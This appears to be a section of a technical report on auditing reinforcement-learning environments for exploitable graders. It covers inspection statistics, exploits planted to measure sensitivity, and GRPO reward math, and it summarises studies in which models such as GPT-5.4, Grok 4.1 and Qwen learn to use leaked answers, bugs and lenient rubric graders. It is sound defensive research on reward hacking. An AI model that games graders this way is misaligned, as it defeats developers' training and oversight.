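An auditor who only wants to find exploits would still start with the first stratum, because 100 inspections there find 16 exploitable tasks and 100 in the second find 6. But the same inspections miss 4 exploitable tasks in the first stratum and 14 in the second. If the developer repairs everything found, the second stratum becomes the more dangerous one, even though it looked safer. In that stratum, a better attacker or access to the grader's code would help more than extra inspections of the same kind.

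### More tasks or more inspections per task

With a fixed budget, the auditor can inspect many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. If a share p of tasks is exploitable and the auditor inspects each chosen task k times, n inspections cover n/k tasks and find on average

(n/k) × p × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

exploitable tasks. This is largest when k is 1. The table shows 100 inspections in stratum C, where 20% of tasks are exploitable, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms.

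| Inspections per task | Tasks inspected | Expected finds | Chance that a task with only clean results is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 7.5 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 4.7 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 3.9 | 0.8% |

A second inspection finds fewer exploits because the first has already caught half of the exploitable tasks. A task from C with one clean result has an 11.1% chance of being exploitable, so inspecting it again has a 5.6% chance of finding an exploit, compared with 10% for a new task. Repeating inspections to find exploits is worthwhile only if a repeat takes less than about 56% as long as a first inspection, as it might if the environment is already running.

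Inspecting more tasks once each is also better for catching a rare exploit than inspecting fewer tasks twice. If five of B's tasks contain the exploit, inspecting 100 tasks once has about an 18% chance of catching it with perfect sensitivity and about a 10% chance at a sensitivity of 0.5. At that lower sensitivity, inspecting 50 tasks twice has a 7% chance.

Between strata, though, a second inspection can be more likely to find an exploit than a first. A task from D with one clean result is still exploitable with probability one third, so a second inspection finds an exploit about 17% of the time, more often than a first inspection in C. An auditor who has inspected every task in D once should therefore reinspect those with clean results before starting on C.

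The auditor needs to inspect a task repeatedly when they have to clear that particular task, for instance because it will receive a large share of the training episodes. To reduce the chance that a task from C is exploitable to less than 1%, the auditor needs two clean inspections at a sensitivity of 0.8, five at 0.5, or nine at 0.3 (last column of the table).

These figures assume that inspections are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of finding an exploit in an exploitable task, whatever earlier inspections found. Zeng and colleagues' results show that repeated attempts by one model are not independent. When Claude Opus 5 had neither hints nor the grader's code, 70% of its attempts succeeded. Three independent attempts at that rate would have missed 3% of the tasks, but its three attempts missed 13%. For Gemini, three independent attempts would have missed 45% of the tasks,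 but its three attempts missed 63%. Some tasks are easy for a given attacker and others are nearly impossible, so another attempt often fails where the last one did.

Rajan's runs show a similar pattern. The totals imply that Sonnet 5.5 exploited 21 tasks in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. Independent runs with the same average success would have given roughly 18, 14 and 3. The numbers are small, but they suggest that tasks differ in difficulty.

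Clean results from one attacker are therefore weaker evidence than the table implies. In a stratum where 20% of tasks are flawed, a task that survives three attempts like those of Claude Opus 5 has about a 3% chance of being exploitable, compared with 0.7% if the attempts were independent. Using a different attacker, or showing the attacker the grader's code, should clear a task more reliably than repeating the same inspection.

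### Planted exploits

An auditor can estimate sensitivity by planting exploits and counting how many the inspectors find:

1. Draw some tasks at random from each stratum and add a known exploit to a copy of each.
2. Mix the altered copies with ordinary tasks, so that inspectors can't tell which are which.
3. Inspect them all in the usual way.
4. Divide the number of planted exploits found by the number planted.

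If inspectors find 24 of 40, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. An observed flaw rate of 10% would then correspond to a true rate of about 17%, with a range of 14% to 22% from the uncertainty about sensitivity alone. Estimating specificity takes a separate set of tasks that the auditor is confident are sound.

Checking methods can differ widely in accuracy on the same planted cases. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of evaluating computer-use agents, altered recorded attempts to create 28 cases with known correct verdicts. One checker got all 28 right, another 24 and a third 10. Even the perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 90%.

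Recent work makes it easy to plant exploits automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds exploits to text-based games, along with monitoring that records their use, so no judge has to interpret what the model did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses a script to do the same for 89 terminal tasks. The paper calls its method "sound but not complete" because every use it records is real, but it doesn't record the use of exploits that nobody planted.

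The models in these two studies were trying to solve the tasks and had no instructions to look for exploits, so the rates are not sensitivities. They still suggest that results for one kind of planted exploit don't reliably predict results for another. In the games, GPT-5.4 never used a leaked answer but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast used the leaked answer in 56% of trials and the bug in 32%. An auditor should therefore plant several kinds of exploit and report the sensitivity to each.

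The main objection to planting flaws is that they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Software testers have evidence for both. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers, which search for bugs by trying huge numbers of altered inputs, on software containing both planted and natural bugs. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones, even with more than 80 years of computing time. The planted bugs tended to lie close to the code the program runs most often. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) found that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while small automatic changes to the code produced bugs similar to real ones.

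Correcting the observed exploit rate by the share of planted exploits that inspectors find gives too low a rate if planted exploits are easier to find than natural ones, and too high a rate if they are harder to find. For example, if inspectors find 80% of planted exploits but only 40% of natural ones, the correction raises an observed rate of 10% to 12.5%, when the true rate is 25%.

A developer that has repaired its graders could reduce this problem by restoring some of the old versions for the test. The flaws in those versions arose naturally, but earlier inspections found them, so they are probably easier to find than the flaws that remain. The sensitivity measured this way is therefore likely an upper limit on the sensitivity to the remaining flaws.

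## Records of training runs: episode share, reward size and change over time

Inspecting a grader can reveal an exploit, but not how often a model uses it. An exploit affects training only through attempts that use it and earn reward. Records of training runs show how many attempts each task receives, and an auditor can check the rewarded attempts for incorrect work.

### A task's exposure

A model that rarely attempts an exploitable task has few chances to find the exploit. In a run of a million episodes on the invented collection, the model attempts each task in stratum D 300 times and each task in stratum A about 67 times. If each attempt at an exploitable task has a 0.5% chance of finding the exploit, the model has a 78% chance of finding it at least once in a given D task and a 28% chance in a given A task.

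A task's exposure takes this into account:

exposure = episode share × use rate × effect on the update

The use rate is the chance that an attempt at the task uses an exploit. The effect on the update is how strongly training reinforces such an attempt. If any of these factors is zero, the exposure is zero. The episode-weighted flaw rate leaves out the last two factors, so it is an upper limit on the share of attempts that use an exploit.

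In the example, this limit is 14.7%. The Neyman allocation for it assigns 124, 28, 142 and 106 inspections to strata A, B, C and D. C and D therefore get 248 of the 400 inspections, compared with 118 in the allocation for the task-level rate.

These figures assume that episodes are spread evenly across the tasks in each stratum. If D's exploitable tasks received twice as many episodes as its sound ones, they would take up two thirds of D's episodes instead of half, and the overall rate would be 17.2%. An auditor can allow for this by weighting each inspected task by its episode share. The estimated rate for a stratum is then the total episode share of the exploitable tasks in the sample divided by that of all tasks in the sample.

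### Why reward size often makes no difference

Whether a larger reward makes an exploit more harmful depends on the training method. In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, training converts the rewards R_1 to R_G from a group of G attempts at one task into advantages:

advantage of attempt i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Multiplying all of a task's rewards by a constant does not change the advantages under this formula, so reward size is useless as a risk feature here.

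If every attempt in a group scores the same, every numerator is zero and the group gives no update. This happens when all attempts fail or when all succeed through an exploit. In the second case, the task has stopped reinforcing the exploit, but only because the model already uses it every time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update for pass/fail rewards. If k of the G attempts pass, the update equals the average difference between passing and failing attempts, in terms of how they would change the model, multiplied by

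√(k(G − k)) / G

For a group of eight attempts, this factor is 0.5 with four passes, 0.33 with one or seven, and zero with none or eight. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts gives no update is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would give no update.

How strongly training reinforces an exploit depends more on the model's honest success rate than on the size of the reward. Under GRPO, when k of G attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). In a group of eight, an exploit has an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven attempts fail, but 0.38 if six succeed honestly and one fails. Training therefore reinforces the exploit seven times as strongly on the task that the model otherwise fails. A low pass rate is a reason to repair a known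 exploit sooner, though it is not evidence that a task has one.

Real training runs include many groups of attempts in which only wrong work earns reward. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where leaky tests inflated the training reward, Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) used GRPO to train small models on 250 short Python tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang counted a passing program as a false positive if it failed a much larger set of tests. In about 12% of the groups where any attempt passed, every passing attempt was a false positive, so training could reinforce only wrong programs.

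### When reward size does matter

Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), omit the division by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that this "preserves the true scale of reward differences". In these versions, multiplying a task's rewards by ten makes its update ten times as large, so reward size belongs in the risk score.

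*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for omitting the division because the division gives too much weight to nearly unanimous groups. By Bay and Yearick's formula, with the division, the update from a group with one pass in eight is 66% as large as the update from an evenly split group. Without the division, it is 44% as large. The division therefore raises the relative weight of lopsided groups, but an evenly split group still has the largest update.

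Reward size can also matter slightly when the division by the standard deviation is kept. *OR Else* (2026) describes a version that divides by the standard deviation or a small fixed number, whichever is larger. If a task's rewards differ so little that the fixed number applies, scaling them up increases the update.

The more common exception is a difference in reward between attempts at the same task. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one honest solution receives a reward of 1, one exploit receives 0.1 and six failures receive 0. The mean is 0.14, so the exploit's advantage is negative and training discourages it. If the exploit received 0.5, the mean would be 0.19 and training would encourage it. An auditor should therefore compare an exploit's reward with those of ordinary attempts at the same task, not with rewards on other tasks.

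The training method also affects which parts of a combined reward a model learns to earn. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model received separate rewards for calling software tools correctly and for using the right format. After training with standard GRPO, 76% of its answers had the right format, but none did when it was trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. An exploit of the format check would presumably have mattered much more under standard GRPO.

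### Wrong work among rewarded attempts

Rajan checked three public collections of attempts that had passed their tasks' tests. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym trained models to imitate such attempts, so the collections are not records of reinforcement learning. The tests still served as the reward, because the models imitated only attempts that passed them.

| Collection | Attempts checked | Judged wrong | Rate | How the attempts were chosen |
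|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 | 6.9% | One per task, from 12 repositories not chosen at random |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 | 5.4% | One per task, from 5 repositories |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 | 2.3% | One per task, in proportion to each repository's share of rewarded attempts |

Models wrote short programs that ran each attempt and the reference solution on the same inputs. In SWE-smith, 169 attempts (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference solution on an input that the task described. A model then judged 60 of these wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong, so 6.4% of attempts were wrong if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. Models gave all the final verdicts in the three audits, and no person labelled any of the cases.

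These rates measure something different from the share of exploitable tasks. An exploitable task adds nothing to them if no attempt uses its exploit, and failed attempts do not count at all. Let e_i be a task's episode share, u_i the chance that an attempt earns reward through an exploit, and h_i the chance that it earns reward honestly. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

Σ e_i u_i / Σ e_i (h_i + u_i)

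Suppose that, in the invented collection, the model successfully uses exploits in 10% of its attempts at exploitable tasks, and half of all attempts earn reward. Rewarded exploits then make up 1.47% of all attempts, or 2.9% of rewarded attempts, far below both the task-level and the episode-weighted flaw rates.

Rajan's results for the DeepSWE benchmark show that the share of submissions that are wrong can be much smaller than the share of tasks affected. He checked 1,344 passing submissions from five leading models on 103 tasks, leaving out tasks that had already been repaired or excluded. Twelve submissions (0.9%) were judged wrong, but they came from eight tasks, or 7.8% of those he checked.

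The three collections in the table also can't be ranked by these rates. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples omit attempts that exactly matched the reference solution. Counting those as correct would lower the rates to roughly 6.4% and 4.6%, if the checked attempts are typical of the rest. The Open-SWE-Traces audit used a stricter review, and its rate would be 4.4% if it included every case that only one of two screening models marked wrong. Only this sample reflects how rewarded attempts are divided among repositories, but within a repository, a task with fifty rewarded attempts counts no more than a task with one.

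### How exploit use changes during training

Exploits that are almost absent at the start of training can become common. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs, describes secretly rewarding a small model for using a particular word. In stories about an ancient forest, "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 47.7% after 100 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and passed 50% after 18 steps.

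The rarer word probably took longer mainly because it had to appear before training could reinforce it. At the initial rates, about 18% of 128-attempt batches would contain "Tuesday" and about 87% would contain "midnight". A low initial use rate is therefore weak evidence that an exploit will remain rare.

The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the model adopted the rewarded word. When that word was "silver", its use reached 50% after 38 steps if the visible task was almost impossible, 47 to 51 steps if the model already had full marks, and 58 to 77 steps if the model could still improve gradually. Prime Intellect suggests that the hidden reward has more influence when the visible reward no longer distinguishes between attempts. In these experiments, the word earned extra reward even when the visible task was fully solved, which would not happen with an ordinary pass/fail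 grader.

Zhang found no such growth. The share of false positives among rewarded attempts stayed flat over 400 steps in two families of small models and fell slightly in a third. New runs of 800 steps with two of the families also showed no growth, although a rise of about four percentage points in one family could easily have gone unnoticed.

The type of exploit may explain the difference. Adding a word is a single habit that training can reinforce in any story, whereas Zhang's false positives were mostly ordinary attempts with different mistakes. On the task that produced them most persistently, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. When correct and wrong programs both passed in a group, the reward also gave no advantage to the wrong ones.

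The use of exploits also varies between models. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen 3 models attempted programming tasks with deliberately faulty graders. Unless the researchers told them to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly, if at all. After imitation training on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS models used new kinds of exploit without being asked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen models did so in under 5%. A record of which exploits one model used may therefore be a poor guide to another model's exposure.

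### Weak and strong graders with rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked exploitation during training on medical and scientific questions. The grader, which checked each answer against a list of criteria, was either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly credited but three stronger models all rejected.

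| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |

The four runs are in the same order in both columns, so a check before training would have ranked them correctly. It would not have shown how large the problem would become, or that the problem would grow with the weak grader and stay roughly level with the strong one. The evidence is limited because each combination was run only once and a panel of models judged the graders.

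The graders made nearly the same kinds of mistake throughout training. They mainly gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for content the answer merely implied, or for staying on the right general topic. An inspector who knows these weaknesses from early answers could therefore look for them in later ones.

Even a correctly applied rubric can reward worse work. Judges using the rubric preferred the model's answers after medical training with the strong grader on 86% of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including material, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. An inspection should therefore cover both the rubric and the grader's use of it.

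### Estimating exploit use before it is common

An auditor would like to know which exploits a model is about to learn, but counting is impractical while they are very rare. In a later study, EleutherAI tried to estimate their frequency with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so:

1. Train a copy of the model on examples of exploits.
2. Take the opening words of the copy's reasoning and have the original model continue from them, so that it uses exploits more often.
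3. Weight each resulting exploit by the probability of its opening under the original model, divided by its probability under the copy.

The correction works like weighting by inclusion probability. The resulting estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low if the samples miss the most likely routes to an exploit.

EleutherAI tested the method on saved versions of a model that was learning exploits by imitation. At the first saved version, about 0.03% of ordinary attempts used an exploit, though this rate is uncertain because it came from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The estimate was roughly 100,000 times too low. At step 44, the measured rate was 6.6% and the estimate was 1.2%. Later estimates exceeded 100%, while the measured rates were between 35% and 61%.

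The early estimates were too low partly because the first exploits looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting, cheating or anything similar. The openings from the copy pushed the model towards deliberate exploits, so they missed this more common kind. An auditor who relies on an attacker told to cheat could also miss accidental exploits.

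The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. With estimates up to about step 5, a kind that later passed 10% had a 90% chance of ranking above one that did not. With estimates up to about step 14, the chance was 100%.

That was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had only 16 cases, and most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. Nobody has shown that the method can predict which exploits will spread within a single reinforcement learning run. For now, a rising estimate is a reason to inspect the affected tasks sooner, but the auditor should not use it as the use rate when calculating exposure.

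### Weights fixed before training

A check before training can predict which tasks will reward incorrect programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share of passing programs that were false positives, meaning they failed the larger test set. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the false-positive share during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. On tasks with at least one false positive in the initial check, 45.9% of rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

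This supports using early attempts to rank tasks, but it does not support setting a task's weight to zero because its exploit is currently rare. Suppose use rates in the invented collection change as follows.

| Stratum | Episodes on exploitable tasks | Use rate early | Episodes using an exploit early | Use rate late | Episodes using an exploit late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 1% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.02% |
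| B | 0.2% | 1% | 0.002% | 1% | 0.002% |
| C | 5.0% | 10% | 0.50% | 12% | 0.60% |
| D | 7.5% | 1% | 0.075% | 40% | 3.0% |
| Whole collection | 14.7% | – | 0.60% | – | 3.6% |

An auditor who divided 400 inspections in proportion to early exploit use would put about 335 in C and 50 in D, and would find about 25 of D's 250 exploitable tasks before the exploits there spread. An auditor who divided them in proportion to the episodes expected on exploitable tasks would put about 204 in D and find 102. Before training, the risk score should therefore depend on episode share and the likelihood of an exploit. Early exploit use should then raise a task's score, but little early use should not lower it.

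### Updating the audit as records accumulate

Episode shares can change during a run even if the graders stay the same. Bay and Yearick describe DAPO, a training method that discards groups whose attempts all score the same and samples more to replace them. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails then contribute nothing to the updates. An auditor of such a run should calculate episode shares from the groups that training kept. A hard task may contribute nothing for a long time, then suddenly start contributing when the model finds an exploit and some of its attempts pass.

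The auditor can often account for new episode shares without repeating any inspections. Suppose D's share doubles from 15% to 30% and the other strata shrink in proportion. The task-level flaw rate is still 7.75%, but the episode-weighted rate rises from 14.7% to 20.9%. An auditor who has already made the 124, 28, 142 and 106 inspections can estimate the new rate by multiplying each stratum's observed flaw rate by its new episode share and adding the results. The standard error of this estimate is 1.76 percentage points, compared with 1.41 before the change. Another 100 inspections in D would reduce it to about 1.44 points, even without the correction for having inspected so much of the stratum.

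Rewarded attempts can also reveal exploitable tasks that earlier checks missed. In Zhang's experiment, attempts made during training exposed false positives on 74 tasks where the initial check had found none. Of the 250 tasks, 18 accounted for about half of all rewarded false positives. A random sample of 25 tasks would include only about two of those 18, so an auditor can avoid many inspections by using the records to find them.

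Finding them still requires an independent check of the attempts, such as a reference solution or additional tests. That check will also wrongly flag some attempts as exploits. Zhang's review classed only about 48% of the main model's false positives as definitely wrong programs. Many of the others were flagged because of faults in the larger test set.

Auditors can check a random sample of rewarded attempts at regular intervals and move some of the next task inspections to any stratum where wrong work is increasing. The intervals need to be short because in Prime Intellect's experiments, use of the rewarded word rose from almost nothing to about half of attempts in roughly 20 steps. A check every 100 steps could miss the entire rise.

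Sampling the model's attempts cannot replace inspecting graders. By the rule of three, auditors would need almost 1,900 rewarded attempts with no exploits to rule out a use rate as low as the initial rate for "Tuesday". An inspector may be able to find the same weakness by reading or attacking the grader once, before the model has exploited it. Random inspections should therefore continue throughout the run, even in strata with no recorded exploits.
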